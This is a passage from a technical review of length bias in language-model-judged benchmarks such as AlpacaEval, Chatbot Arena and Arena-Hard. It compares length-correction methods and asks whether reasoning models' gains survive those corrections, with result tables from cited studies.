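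On the leaderboard of March 2024, the correction mostly helped commercial models, which tended to write shorter answers. The 0613 version of GPT-4 averaged 1,140 characters per answer, compared with 2,049 for the reference answers. Its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, and it moved up 20 places. A version of the open-weight model Mistral that the company Snorkel had trained on preference data averaged 2,616 characters. Its win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, and it dropped eight places. Open models that their developers had trained on preferences lost the most. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with developers having exploited the judge's length bias, although such training could also lengthen answers unintentionally.

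### Agreement with human voters

The second test compares how AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena rank the 38 models that appeared on both. Dubois and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two lists order the same items. It rose from 0.94 for raw win rates to 0.98 for corrected ones. The p-value for the improvement was 0.07, so chance alone could produce an increase this large, though it would be fairly unlikely to.

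Spearman correlation also does not account for the uncertainty in each model's position. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), a post by the research group that started Chatbot Arena, argues that the measure therefore gives too little information about closely matched models at the top. LMSYS instead used a measure of agreement with Chatbot Arena that accounts for 95% confidence intervals. Length-controlled AlpacaEval scored 81.2%, compared with 89.1% for Arena-Hard and 26.1% for MT-Bench, an older benchmark with 160 prompts. LMSYS created Arena-Hard, so it had an interest in the comparison.

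Chatbot Arena voters may themselves favor long answers, and the Arena ranking at the time was not corrected for length. Correcting a language-model judge's verdicts for length could still improve agreement with these voters if the judge rewarded length more than they did. The higher correlation is some evidence that it did, but it does not show that the correction removes the right amount, because the Arena ranking may also reflect a preference for length.

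Researchers often use the corrected rate to compare versions of a single model, which is harder than ordering 38 different systems. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses it to compare versions of Llama 3 8B trained on four datasets with five methods. The paper justifies this choice by the corrected rate's high correlation with human rankings. But a benchmark that orders strong and weak models correctly can still misjudge two variants that differ mainly in how much they write, as thinking and non-thinking variants do.

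### Cutting bad answers short to raise the score

A length correction creates a new way to cheat. Suppose a developer can tell which of a model's answers will lose. The developer cuts these to a few characters and leaves unchanged only the answers that are much better than the reference answers and about as long. Almost every short answer loses and the few full-length answers win, so a regression fitted to these verdicts attributes the losses to length and predicts a high win rate for answers as long as the reference answers.

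Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers. The raw win rate was 3.7%, as expected for mostly useless fragments. The length-controlled rate was 25.9% without the extra penalty on φ and 12.2% with it. The penalty lowers the rate because it makes the fit attribute poor results to the model first and only what remains to length. They found that the penalty made almost no difference for unmanipulated models.

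Even with the penalty, the corrected rate was more than three times the raw one. The manipulation still would not have helped here, since the versions of GPT-4 on the leaderboard had corrected rates of 30.2% or more with complete answers. It matters mainly because it shows that the formula can be badly wrong about answers of equal length when the data include few of them and those few are unusual.

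### Length-balanced and length-normalized win rates

Users of AlpacaEval had proposed simpler corrections, such as the length-balanced win rate. This is the average of two win rates, one for prompts where the model's answer is longer than the reference answer and one for prompts where it is shorter. Suppose a model writes the longer answer on 700 prompts and wins 70% of them, and writes the shorter answer on the other 105 and wins 40%. Its raw win rate is 66%, but its length-balanced win rate is 55%, the average of 70% and 40%.

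This method needs no assumption about the shape of the length effect, but it gives the smaller group half the weight no matter how small that group is. With 105 prompts, the 40% win rate has a standard error of about 5 points. With five prompts, the standard error would be about 22 points, and the average of the two groups would be too noisy to use.

Truncating most of a model's answers can inflate its length-balanced win rate, because the few long answers left count as much as all the short ones. If 20 intact answers win 85% of the time and 785 truncated answers win 2%, the raw win rate is 4% but the length-balanced rate is 43.5%. Dubois and colleagues measured a gain of 40.8 points in the length-balanced rate when they tried this attack.

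The length-normalized win rate divides the raw rate by a number that depends on how much longer the model's answers are on average than its opponent's. In the version that worked best for Dubois and colleagues, this number is a logistic function of the average difference. The method is easy to apply, but the result isn't a true win rate because the two models' rates may not add up to 100%. For example, if a wordy model wins 66% with a divisor of 1.2 and its opponent wins 34% with a divisor of 0.8, the rates become 55% and 42.5%. The method also ignores whether the model won on the prompts where it wrote more or on the others, because it uses only the average difference.

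| Method | Points gained by truncation | Spread between concise, ordinary and detailed answers | Correlation with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0 | 26% | 0.94 |
| Length-normalized | 3.6 | 15% | 0.96 |
| Length-controlled | 8.5 | 10% | 0.98 |
| Length-balanced | 40.8 | 15% | 0.95 |

The differences in correlation are small for a sample of this size. The third column shows the regression's advantage over the other corrections more clearly. Normalization is the most resistant of the three to truncation.

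### Comparing with a reference answer of similar length

Hu and colleagues change which answers the judge compares instead of adjusting the verdicts afterwards. Their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, has five reference answers for each AlpacaEval prompt, which GPT-4 Turbo wrote to fit bands of 0–200, 200–400, 400–600, 600–800 and 800–1,000 words. A tested answer of 450 words is compared with the reference answer from the 400–600 band, so no formula is needed to estimate the win rate at similar lengths.

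To compare the two methods, Hu and colleagues reused GPT-4 Turbo's brief and thorough answers from their earlier experiment and added a third set. The instruction for the third set asked for a richly detailed response in which every part was relevant and logical.

| Instruction | Raw rate, model judge | Raw rate, people | Length-controlled rate, model judge | AdapAlpaca, model judge | AdapAlpaca, people |
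|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 16.0% | 10.8% | 35.2% | 28.4% | 29.6% |
| Thorough | 65.8% | 61.6% | 54.1% | 55.4% | 56.0% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 70.2% | 66.7% | 49.4% | 57.8% | 58.9% |

The regression is meant to predict verdicts on answers of equal length. People's votes on the AdapAlpaca pairs are closer to what it estimates than their raw votes, which were cast on answers of unequal length and may have favored the longer ones. The length-controlled rates differ from the AdapAlpaca votes by about 6, 2 and 10 points. Hu and colleagues conclude that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable, but they base this on an unfair comparison with the raw votes, where the gaps are 24, 7 and 17 points.

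A miss of 10 points is still serious, and here it means that two reasonable corrections of the same answers lead to different conclusions about whether the third instruction improved anything. The instruction raised the raw win rate by 20 points from the 50% that GPT-4 Turbo scores against itself. None of that gain remains in the length-controlled rate, but about 8 points remain with AdapAlpaca, and people agree with that result.

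AdapAlpaca has weaknesses too. Its length bands are wide, especially relative to the length of short answers. A 40-word answer can be compared with a 190-word reference answer, which may partly explain why brief answers still win less than 30% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo also has to write reference answers that fit each band. If it is asked for at least 800 words on a question that needs 50, it will probably pad the answer, making it easier to beat. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that forcing an answer to a given length can change its quality, and that using GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and reference may introduce a bias toward its own preferences.

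AdapAlpaca was also used to examine direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. DPO lengthened the answers of TÜLU 2, a family of open models, by roughly 80 words on average. For the largest model, it raised the win rate from 7.3% to 15.7% on AlpacaEval and from 10.9% to 17.9% on AdapAlpaca. In percentage points, 84% of the gain remains with AdapAlpaca's reference answers. But the starting win rates differ, and on the logistic scale only 67% remains. For the two smaller models, the shares are 68% and 79% in points but 53% and 56% on the logistic scale. An analysis in points would therefore make the improvement seem less dependent on length than it is.

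### Style control for human votes

Voting sites have no reference answers to replace, but they can add length to the Bradley-Terry model. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* describes how Chatbot Arena did this, under the name of style control. For a vote between models A and B, the formula is

P(A beats B) = logistic(β(A) − β(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

where β is a model's strength, each z is a difference in style between the two answers and each γ measures how much that difference affects votes. The four features are length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The fit estimates the strengths and the style coefficients together, and the site then ranks the models by strength alone.

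LMSYS calculates each feature as

z = (amount in A's answer − amount in B's answer) / (amount in A's answer + amount in B's answer)

and rescales the result so that readers can compare the coefficients. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 before rescaling, and answers of 20 and 40 tokens by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. In the AlpacaEval formula, for a given model, both gaps would count the same.

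Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. A one-unit advantage in the rescaled length feature gives a model a 56% chance of beating an equally strong opponent. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Much of these voters' apparent preference for lists may therefore be a preference for longer answers, which tend to contain more lists. By contrast, formatting mostly influenced the choices of Soumik's language-model judges more than padding did.

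| Model | Rank without control | Controlling for length | Controlling for formatting | Controlling for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok 2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Four of these models tied for sixth place before the correction and ranged from fourth to eighteenth after it. On a subset of harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from second place to a tie for first, while GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh. Claude 3 Opus gained more from the formatting control than from the length control, even though length has the larger coefficient. A model's movement depends on both how unusual its style is and how much voters care about that aspect of style.

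LMSYS describes the analysis as observational. If longer answers also tend to be better in ways that the four features don't capture, the length coefficient will include some of the effect of that quality. LMSYS gives the example of an answer to a reasoning question that explains its steps, which makes it both longer and better. The group planned randomized trials to separate the effect of length from that of quality.

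A correction can control for many features besides length. Arena later added the number of emojis and five categories of tone, from very negative to very positive, which a language model assigned. With these controls, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7, which has a more neutral tone, rose. Very positive answers won 64% of their comparisons with neutral ones. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users ask to be insulted for fun. For those users a harsh tone is part of a good answer, so a correction that removes the effect of tone takes away credit the model deserves. The same is true of length when a user asks for a long essay.

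### Arena and Arena-Hard in 2026

Arena now publishes its text, image-understanding, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. Its leaderboards for web development and for image and video generation have only one version. The tracking site LLM Reference lists the style-controlled text ranking as Arena's default view. In late October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led that ranking with a score of about 1,528.

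LMArena, as the company was then called, released the ranking code, so outsiders can fit the rankings to its published votes with or without the style features. LMArena (2025) found that the style coefficients were fairly stable over time in a dataset of 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025.

Arena's corrections vary by type of task. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style affected votes on search answers differently and made the ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking the default for that leaderboard while it studied the difference. In May 2026, it added two more terms to the formula for its text, vision, search and document rankings to correct for biases in the votes it collects by turning some one-to-one chats into comparisons. One bias favors the answer on the left, and the other favors models from the company whose model wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Scale AI's voting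 site controls for loading time as well as length and formatting.

According to SourcePulse, the current version of Arena-Hard also supports style control for token length and formatting. Because style control is optional, two Arena-Hard scores are comparable only if it was applied to both or to neither.

### When almost every answer is longer than the reference

A length-controlled win rate estimates what the win rate would be if the two answers were equally long. To estimate this, the regression needs prompts on which the answers are at least roughly equal in length. Statisticians call this requirement the positivity condition, which says that every situation an estimate refers to must have a real chance of occurring in the data. If a model's answers are nearly all longer or nearly all shorter than the reference answers, the regression has to extrapolate beyond the length differences in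 the data.

Suppose that on every prompt a model's answer is between two and four standard deviations longer than the reference answer. The tanh function in the AlpacaEval formula then always gives a value between 0.96 and 1.00. This makes the length term nearly constant, so it has the same effect as an increase in the model term. If the model wins 66% of its comparisons, the two terms have to add up to about 0.66, but many combinations of values give that sum.

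| Model term | Length coefficient | Predicted raw win rate | Corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0 | 66% | 66% |
| 0.20 | 0.46 | 66% | 55% |
| −0.34 | 1.00 | 66% | 42% |

All three rows fit the verdicts about equally well. In the first, the model is better than the reference model and length has no effect. In the last, it is worse and wins only because it writes more. More prompts of the same kind would not help to choose between the rows.

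The regression still returns a single figure because its penalties on large coefficients favor some combinations over others. The extra penalty on the length coefficient pushes the fit toward the first row, where the corrected rate equals the raw one. This protects the benchmark from truncation, but it can leave much of a consistently wordy model's length advantage in the score.

A consistent length difference is harder to correct for than a large but variable one. If a model's answers average 500 characters longer than the reference answers, with a standard deviation of 100, the average difference is five standard deviations and tanh is close to 1 on every prompt. If the standard deviation is 800, the average difference is about 0.6 standard deviations, and the model's answer is shorter on many prompts. Most leaderboards report only average lengths, which don't distinguish these cases. It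 would be more useful to report the number of prompts on which the two answers are similar in length, and the win rate on those prompts.

The length-balanced rate becomes visibly unstable when one length group is nearly empty, so readers can at least see that there is a problem. AdapAlpaca supplies the missing comparisons by having GPT-4 Turbo write reference answers of suitable length, but it has no references for answers of more than 1,000 words.

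Style control uses one length coefficient for all models, whereas the AlpacaEval regression estimates one for each. If one model always writes more than its opponents, style control can still estimate the effect of length from votes on other pairs and apply that estimate to the longer-winded model. This works if voters reward length equally whichever model wrote the answer, but they may not. An extra 200 words of worked solution could earn a model more votes than 200 words of repetition, yet style control subtracts the same amount for both.

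## What a length correction removes when reasoning lengthens the answer

A length correction subtracts the advantage a model gets from writing more. If the model writes more because it reasoned first, the correction can also subtract part of the advantage it gained from reasoning. In the basement example, it could remove credit for the foil test as well as for the repeated advice.

### Total effect and controlled direct effect

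Reasoning can improve an answer without lengthening it, for example by replacing a wrong diagnosis with the right one. It can also change the verdict by making the answer longer. Statisticians then call length a mediator, because reasoning changes the length and the length in turn changes the verdict. Dubois and colleagues treat length as an undesirable mediator and based their regression on methods for estimating an effect while holding the mediator fixed.

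The total effect of reasoning is the full change in the verdicts when a model reasons before answering, including any change that comes through length. The controlled direct effect is the change that remains when answers have the same length with and without reasoning. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* gives the formula

CDE(m) = E[Y₁ₘ] − E[Y₀ₘ]

where Y₁ₘ is the outcome with the cause present and the mediator set to m, Y₀ₘ is the outcome with the cause absent and the mediator set to the same m, and E is the average. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) has a more general version, which fixes all the other variables in the model and not just one.

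The difference between the raw win rates of a model's thinking and non-thinking variants estimates the total effect of reasoning. The difference between their length-controlled win rates estimates the controlled direct effect, with the answer length m set to the length of the reference answers. Similarly, a study of how education affects wages that compares only people in the same occupation leaves out whatever education contributes by getting people into better-paid occupations.

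In principle, an experiment could measure the controlled direct effect by instructing both variants to write 200-word answers. But a length instruction also changes what a model includes, so the result would reflect the quality of each variant's 200-word answers, not of its usual ones.

### Splitting a gain in log-odds

In an invented example, a non-thinking variant writes answers as long as the reference answers and wins 50% of its comparisons, which is 0 in log-odds. Reasoning raises the log-odds by 0.2 directly and by another 0.6 by making answers longer. Of this 0.6, 0.35 comes from the judge's preference for useful detail and 0.25 from its preference for length alone.

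| What the win rate includes | Log-odds | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct improvement, useful detail and bulk (raw rate) | 0.80 | 69% |
| Direct improvement and useful detail | 0.55 | 63% |
| Direct improvement only (length-controlled rate) | 0.20 | 55% |

If useful detail deserves credit and length alone does not, the fair win rate is 63%. The raw rate is about 6 points too high. The length-controlled rate is about 8 points too low, because the correction removed the reward for useful detail as well as the reward for length alone.

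A regression on lengths and verdicts cannot recover the 63%. The same data could arise if the whole 0.6 were a reward for padding, which would make 55% the fair win rate, or if it were all a reward for useful detail, which would make 69% the fair win rate.

The example also assumes that extra length helps equally with and without reasoning. Suppose the non-thinking variant would gain only 0.3 from writing answers that long, because it would fill them with repetition. The direct effect of reasoning is still 0.2 at the reference length, but at the greater length it is 0.8 − 0.3, or 0.5. Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect of 0.8 therefore attributes either 0.6 or 0.3 to length, depending on which direct effect is used. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, this subtraction has no meaningful causal interpretation when the direct effect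 varies with length. AlpacaEval's regression allows for this variation by giving each model its own length coefficient, but the published rate describes only answers of the reference length. If reasoning mainly helps a model write good long reports, that rate will show little of the benefit.

The subtraction also requires that nothing else influences both length and the verdict, but useful content such as the foil test influences both.

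### Reversing which legal answer is longer

An experiment with lawyers produced figures close to the invented ones. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 carry out 30 legal tasks with prompts meant to produce intermediate, good or excellent work. Practicing lawyers then compared the results. In 99.3% of the comparisons, the answer meant to be better was also longer, so it is hard to separate the effect of quality from that of length in the original votes.

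The researchers therefore reversed the length difference. For example, if the excellent answer had 1,400 words and the weaker one 1,000, Claude rewrote the weaker one to about 1,800. Twelve of the lawyers judged 300 of these revised pairs, having already judged the originals. The excellent answers won 70.3% of the original comparisons and 43.7% of the revised ones.

To split the original advantage of 20.3 points over an even result, Yang and colleagues assume that the reversal changes only the sign of the length effect:

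- before = 50% + Q + L
- after = 50% + Q − L

Of the excellent answers' advantage over a 50% win rate, 13.3 percentage points are associated with length and the other 7.0 are not, so these answers would win 57.0% of comparisons at equal length. About a third of the advantage remains, but the 95% confidence interval for that share is wide, from 6% to 57%.

Yang and colleagues point out that this split does not separate length bias from useful content, since an 1,800-word answer may contain analysis that the 1,000-word version lacked. Writing to a word target may also have changed quality in other ways. In the original comparisons, the size of the length gap made little difference. The better answer won 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest. The lawyers may have responded more to which answer was longer than to how much longer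 it was.

### Biases that remain at equal length

A correction can also remove too little. Suppose 0.15 of the direct improvement of 0.2 comes from headings and a confident tone. The length-controlled rate is still 55%, because neither feature needs extra length. If the added length was all padding, only 0.05 of the improvement should count, and the fair win rate is 51%. This is below both the raw and length-controlled rates, so the fair rate does not always lie between the two published figures.

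Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested whether judges prefer answers that are longer, are formatted as lists, use more jargon, agree more with the user or make vague claims instead of specific ones. They rewrote answers to add each feature. Four reward models and three chat models then chose between the versions, and people judged 100 pairs for each feature. The models preferred the list in 89.5% of pairs and the longer answer in 60.1%.

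People often liked the lists too, so that preference is not clearly a bias. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on about 15% of the list pairs, but on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. The chat models chose the more flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. A vague or flattering answer can be as short as a specific or neutral one, so a length term would not capture the difference.

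When a language model rewrites a text to change one feature, it also changes others, for example by correcting typos. The rewriting method from *RATE* (2024) therefore compares a rewritten answer with a second rewrite that restores the original feature, so that both versions have been through the same process. Under this method, much of the apparent length bias in reward models may prove to be an artifact of cruder comparisons. A correction based on those comparisons would subtract too much for length and leave other biases in place.

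Style control covers headings, bold text and lists, but not tone unless the site adds it. Arena's *Sentiment Control* reports that neutral answers lost to answers in every other tone except mildly negative. *From Lists to Emojis* also describes preferences for links and emojis, and models can exploit these preferences to rise on AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer et al. (2025) found that the preferences of language-model judges did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge and instruction following. Correcting for length alone is unlikely to make those preferences track such measures.

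A length correction can also fail to remove the advantage of length itself. In one of the twenty training runs by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, Llama 3 8B imitated a stronger model's answers, and its answers grew by an average of 1,883 characters. Its length-controlled win rate rose by 7.0 points, the second-largest gain of the twenty. On two versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of questions with known answers, its score rose by an average of only 0.5 and 2.7 points. The run with the best MixEval-Hard results gained 2.9 and 4.4 points there but only 5.1 points in length-controlled win rate, and its answers grew by 520 characters. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspect that the imitating model wrote too few short answers for the regression to work properly. However, the win rate and MixEval-Hard measure different skills, so the mismatch only suggests that the correction failed.

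### Thinking mode on instructions that a program can check

Tests with checkable answers don't depend on a judge's taste. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (June 2026) ran five Qwen3 models on IFEval with thinking on and off. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas" or "write exactly 100 words". After any reasoning text is removed, a program checks whether the final answer meets every instruction. Each model's parameters and the prompts are the same in both modes.

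| Model | Pass rate, thinking off | Pass rate, thinking on | Prompts that thinking fixed | Prompts that thinking broke | Median change in answer length | Mean change in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 62.5% | 59.0% | 8.3% | 11.8% | +16 words | +67 words |
| Qwen3 4B | 73.0% | 70.6% | 5.5% | 7.9% | −9 words | +34 words |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.1% | 73.8% | 5.2% | 6.5% | −2 words | +14 words |
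| Qwen3 14B | 76.5% | 76.0% | 4.8% | 5.4% | −9 words | +11 words |
| Qwen3 32B | 76.2% | 73.9% | 4.6% | 6.8% | −7 words | +21 words |

Reasoning increased the median length of the final answer only for the smallest model. For the other four, the median fell slightly while the mean rose, because a few answers became much longer. We therefore can't assume that reasoning generally lengthens final answers, and a length correction would have little to remove on most of these prompts.

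The small overall losses combine gains and losses, which Senthil Kumar sorted by type of instruction. Thinking helped with five types, labeled Planning, that require counting or coordination across the whole answer. It hurt with nine types, labeled Precision, such as writing everything in lower case, where a single slip means failure. The other eleven showed no stable pattern.

Length could explain the losses on Precision instructions, since a longer answer has more chances to break an instruction. If each sentence has a 1% chance of containing a forbidden comma, a ten-sentence answer fails about 10% of the time and a twenty-sentence answer about 18%. To test this, Senthil Kumar repeated the comparison using only pairs of answers with similar word counts.

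| Pairs included | Share of pairs kept | Change on Planning instructions | Change on Precision instructions | Change on other instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | +5.3 points | −8.5 points | +0.6 points |
| Lengths within 30% | 58% | +4.5 | −1.6 | 0.0 |
| Lengths within 20% | 43% | +3.6 | −1.8 | +0.5 |
| Lengths within 10% | 24% | +4.7 | −2.3 | +1.9 |

When answers of similar length are compared, most of the Planning gain remains, but the Precision loss shrinks by roughly three quarters. In this test, length accounted for much of the harm from thinking and little of the benefit, whereas a judge with a length bias would reward the extra words.

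These figures are imperfect estimates of the controlled direct effect. Matching discards the prompts on which thinking changed the length most, and those may differ from the rest in other ways. One of the Planning instructions sets a word count, so matching those prompts by length partly selects for the outcome itself. Senthil Kumar also chose the groups after looking at the Qwen3 results. Four Hunyuan models gained 11 to 20 points on Planning and lost 5 to 10 on Precision, which supports the grouping. However, the length matching covers only Qwen3.

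The results show that reasoning can improve content at a given length. They don't show how much of a win rate that improvement accounts for, because a judge asked to pick the better answer may not notice a stray comma or count the words.

### Longer reasoning with the same plan

More reasoning text could help a model simply by giving it more computation before it answers. A second study, *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, June 2026), tested this. Wang and Reid sampled many solutions to the same mathematics problems from each of 25 models, then paired shorter and longer solutions from the same model that followed the same plan. The longer solution in each pair had at least 1.5 times as many tokens. A Qwen model checked that the plans matched, with the numbers hidden, and Claude Opus 4.8 repeated the check.

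| Models | Longer minus shorter, plans checked by Qwen | Longer minus shorter, plans checked by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | +1.9 points (1.0 to 2.7) | +3.2 points (2.2 to 4.3) |
| Other reasoning models | −0.5 (−1.0 to 0.0) | −0.7 (−1.2 to −0.1) |
| Models not trained to reason | +0.4 (−1.6 to 2.3) | −2.4 (−4.6 to −0.2) |

The table shows differences in accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark, with 95% confidence intervals. Extra text made almost no difference for reasoning models outside the DeepSeek-R1-Distill group. On GSM8K, an easier set of arithmetic problems, it raised the accuracy of some models not trained to reason, including Mistral 7B, which gained 7.9 points.

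For Qwen3 4B, the relationship between reasoning length and accuracy was close to zero when plans were matched. Without matching, longer reasoning looked harmful (a correlation of −0.25) because the model wrote more on attempts that were going badly. The relationship between final answer length and quality may be misleading in a similar way, since a question's difficulty can affect both how much a model writes and how well it does.

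Wang and Reid also labeled what the extra text contained. Longer solutions that succeeded where the shorter ones failed tended to contain more checking, such as substituting the result back into the equation. Restatement and elaboration made no consistent difference. In a separate experiment, they padded concise reasoning with fluent but irrelevant text and gave it to six models. The padding brought little or no improvement. Genuine explanation of similar length beat the padded version by 2 to 25 points, depending on the model.

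This study concerns the length of the reasoning text, not of the final answer. A length correction does not count hidden reasoning, so the results do not show whether the correction removes deserved credit. They do make it less likely that a gain from reasoning comes from the amount of hidden text alone. Because the study matches the plans, it also cannot measure gains from finding a better plan, a major way reasoning could help.

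### The case for correcting

Raters can prefer the longer answer even when the shorter one is better on what matters most. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), raters scored answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical errors. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the winners in comparisons of clinical answers were systematically longer. Answers from more strongly preferred models also tended to score lower on the safety-critical parts of a rubric. A developer who relied on the raw win rate could therefore choose the wordier and less safe model.

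Correcting also makes it harder to raise a score by asking for detail, as some reasoning prompts do.

### The case for crediting detail

Users often need the detail in longer answers. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) asked five models for advice on 100 everyday decisions and checked the answers for critical information, such as a carbon monoxide warning for a generator near an attached garage. Without a stored preference about length, 4% to 16% of answers lacked at least one critical item, depending on the model. When the model's memory included the note "Prefers short, simple answers", the share rose for every model, from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 4% to 14% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Between 78% and 96% of the answers with omissions gave no sign that anything was missing.

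A length correction may remove the credit that a longer answer earns by including the warning about distance from the house. But a short answer can include it too. With the same note in memory, Gemini Flash-Lite did so in 23 words. If reasoning helps a model decide what to keep, some of the benefit should appear even when the answers are the same length.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) sets a more precise goal for reward models. Length should not change the score when correctness is the same, but the models need not be neutral about length in general. This works for mathematics, where the correct answer is known and a model can make a solution wordier without making it wrong. For open-ended advice, it is difficult to decide which answers are equally good. The paper also cites earlier work showing that techniques for removing length bias often overcorrect and make models perform worse.

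### Reporting both rates

Some researchers report both raw and length-controlled win rates because the two measure different things. Dubois and colleagues show both alongside average answer length, and they list comparing answers at equal length among their method's simplifying assumptions.

*Towards Spec Learning* (2026) reports length-controlled win rates alongside the raw ones. It interprets a fall after correction as a sign that length was inflating the score, and a rise as a sign that length was holding it down. "Inflating" is too strong if some of the extra text was useful, but the comparison still shows how much of the result is associated with length. The corrected rates were within 6 points of the raw ones and never changed which side won. On one dataset, the tested method lost although its answers were on average 466 characters shorter than the control's, and *Towards Spec Learning*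 concludes that length can't be blamed for the loss.

*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) does the same for Arena-Hard. QGLAS, its method for training a model without encouraging length, scores 20.4 on hard prompts before the correction and 17.3 after. Three alternatives score 14.1, 16.6 and 16.9 after the correction, so QGLAS still leads, but by only 0.4 points.

The hypothetical thinking variant would have a raw win rate of 69% and a length-corrected rate of 55%, compared with 50% without reasoning. The correction would remove the 14 points of the 19-point gain that are associated with added length. Determining how many of those 14 points reflect better answers requires other evidence, such as a test with checkable answers or a reader who marks which of the added sentences were useful.

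## Matched experiments on models prompted or trained to reason

Researchers have used two methods to compare models that differ in little except whether they reason before answering. Some give one model two different prompts. Others train two copies of a model, one to reason first and one to answer directly.

### Prompting a model to think first

Asking a model to think before answering lowered its win rate when the model had not been trained to do so. *Thinking LLMs* tested Llama 3 8B Instruct with no extra instruction, with a generic request for a thought process, and with a specific request for a draft and an evaluation of it. The judge saw only the final answer.

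| Prompt | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Mean length of final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9% | 20.6% | 2,878 characters |
| Generic thought prompt | 17.3% | 14.1% | 1,717 characters |
| Specific thought prompt | 16.4% | 12.4% | 1,300 characters |

Although both thought prompts ask for detail, the final answers were 40% to 55% shorter. A judge that favors length would penalize the model for this on Arena-Hard, where the win rates are not adjusted for length. The AlpacaEval win rates should already be adjusted, but the generic prompt lowered the model's log-odds of winning by 0.46 on both benchmarks.

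Brevity may still explain part of the AlpacaEval loss. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, its length-controlled win rate fell by eight points, because short answers can leave out things readers need. The losses therefore don't show that the thoughts were bad. On GSM8K's arithmetic problems, accuracy fell only slightly, from 79.2% to 77.1%. Llama already works through such problems in its answer without being asked, so the "direct" condition there includes reasoning too.

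Bhaskar and colleagues found a larger loss with a bigger model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. A system prompt telling it to plan its response before writing it cut its length-controlled win rate from 42.0% to 21.8%, a drop of 0.95 in log-odds. Its WildBench score fell from 16.3 to −14.5 on a scale from −100 to 100, and its creative writing score fell from 59.4 to 54.8. They don't report answer lengths for this comparison, so we can't tell whether the 70B model also shortened its answers.

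*Thinking LLMs* attributes the losses to earlier training, which heavily optimizes such models for direct answers. If that is right, a fair test of reasoning requires training the model to reason before it answers.

### Thought Preference Optimization

The training method in *Thinking LLMs* is called Thought Preference Optimization (TPO). It starts from the prompted Llama 3 8B model and repeats these steps for up to four rounds:

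1. The model responds to 5,000 new user instructions, eight times each, writing thoughts and then an answer.
2. Software removes the thoughts, and a judge scores the eight answers.
3. The best and worst answers, with their thoughts put back, become a preference pair.
4. The model trains on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO).

Nobody grades the thoughts themselves. The scores in step 2 include a penalty for length.

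The baseline is a second copy of Llama that answers directly. It is trained the same way, with the same judge, instructions and loss function, so this comparison isolates the effect of the thoughts much better than comparing two unrelated models would. The table covers the setup with the specific thought prompt, which gave the best results.

| Training round | AlpacaEval (length-controlled), direct | AlpacaEval (length-controlled), thinking | Arena-Hard, direct | Arena-Hard, thinking |
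|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 24.9% | 16.4% | 20.6% | 12.4% |
| 1 | 37.6% | 31.0% | 29.9% | 26.6% |
| 2 | 41.1% | 44.9% | 33.0% | 33.2% |
| 3 | 45.2% | 52.5% | 31.7% | 33.7% |
| 4 | 48.4% | 50.8% | 32.2% | 37.3% |

The published win rates with and without thinking are 52.5% and 48.4% on AlpacaEval, and 37.3% and 33.0% on Arena-Hard. Each figure is the best in its column, so the four come from four different models. The lead is less consistent when models from the same round are compared. Thinking leads by 7.3 points on AlpacaEval and 2.0 on Arena-Hard in round 3, and by 2.4 and 5.1 points in round 4.

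These leads are also not large compared with chance variation. The published AlpacaEval gain is 4.1 points. On 805 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of up to about 2.5 points.

### Whether length explains the TPO gains

*Thinking LLMs* describes its Arena-Hard figures as default win rates and mentions no length or style correction, so they are raw. Length bias is still an unlikely explanation for the thinking model's 4.3-point gain on the benchmark, because its answers were much shorter than the direct model's. After one round they averaged 1,431 characters, against 2,787 for the direct model, and neither model's answers grew much in later rounds. If the judge favored length, the raw comparison put the thinking model at a disadvantage.

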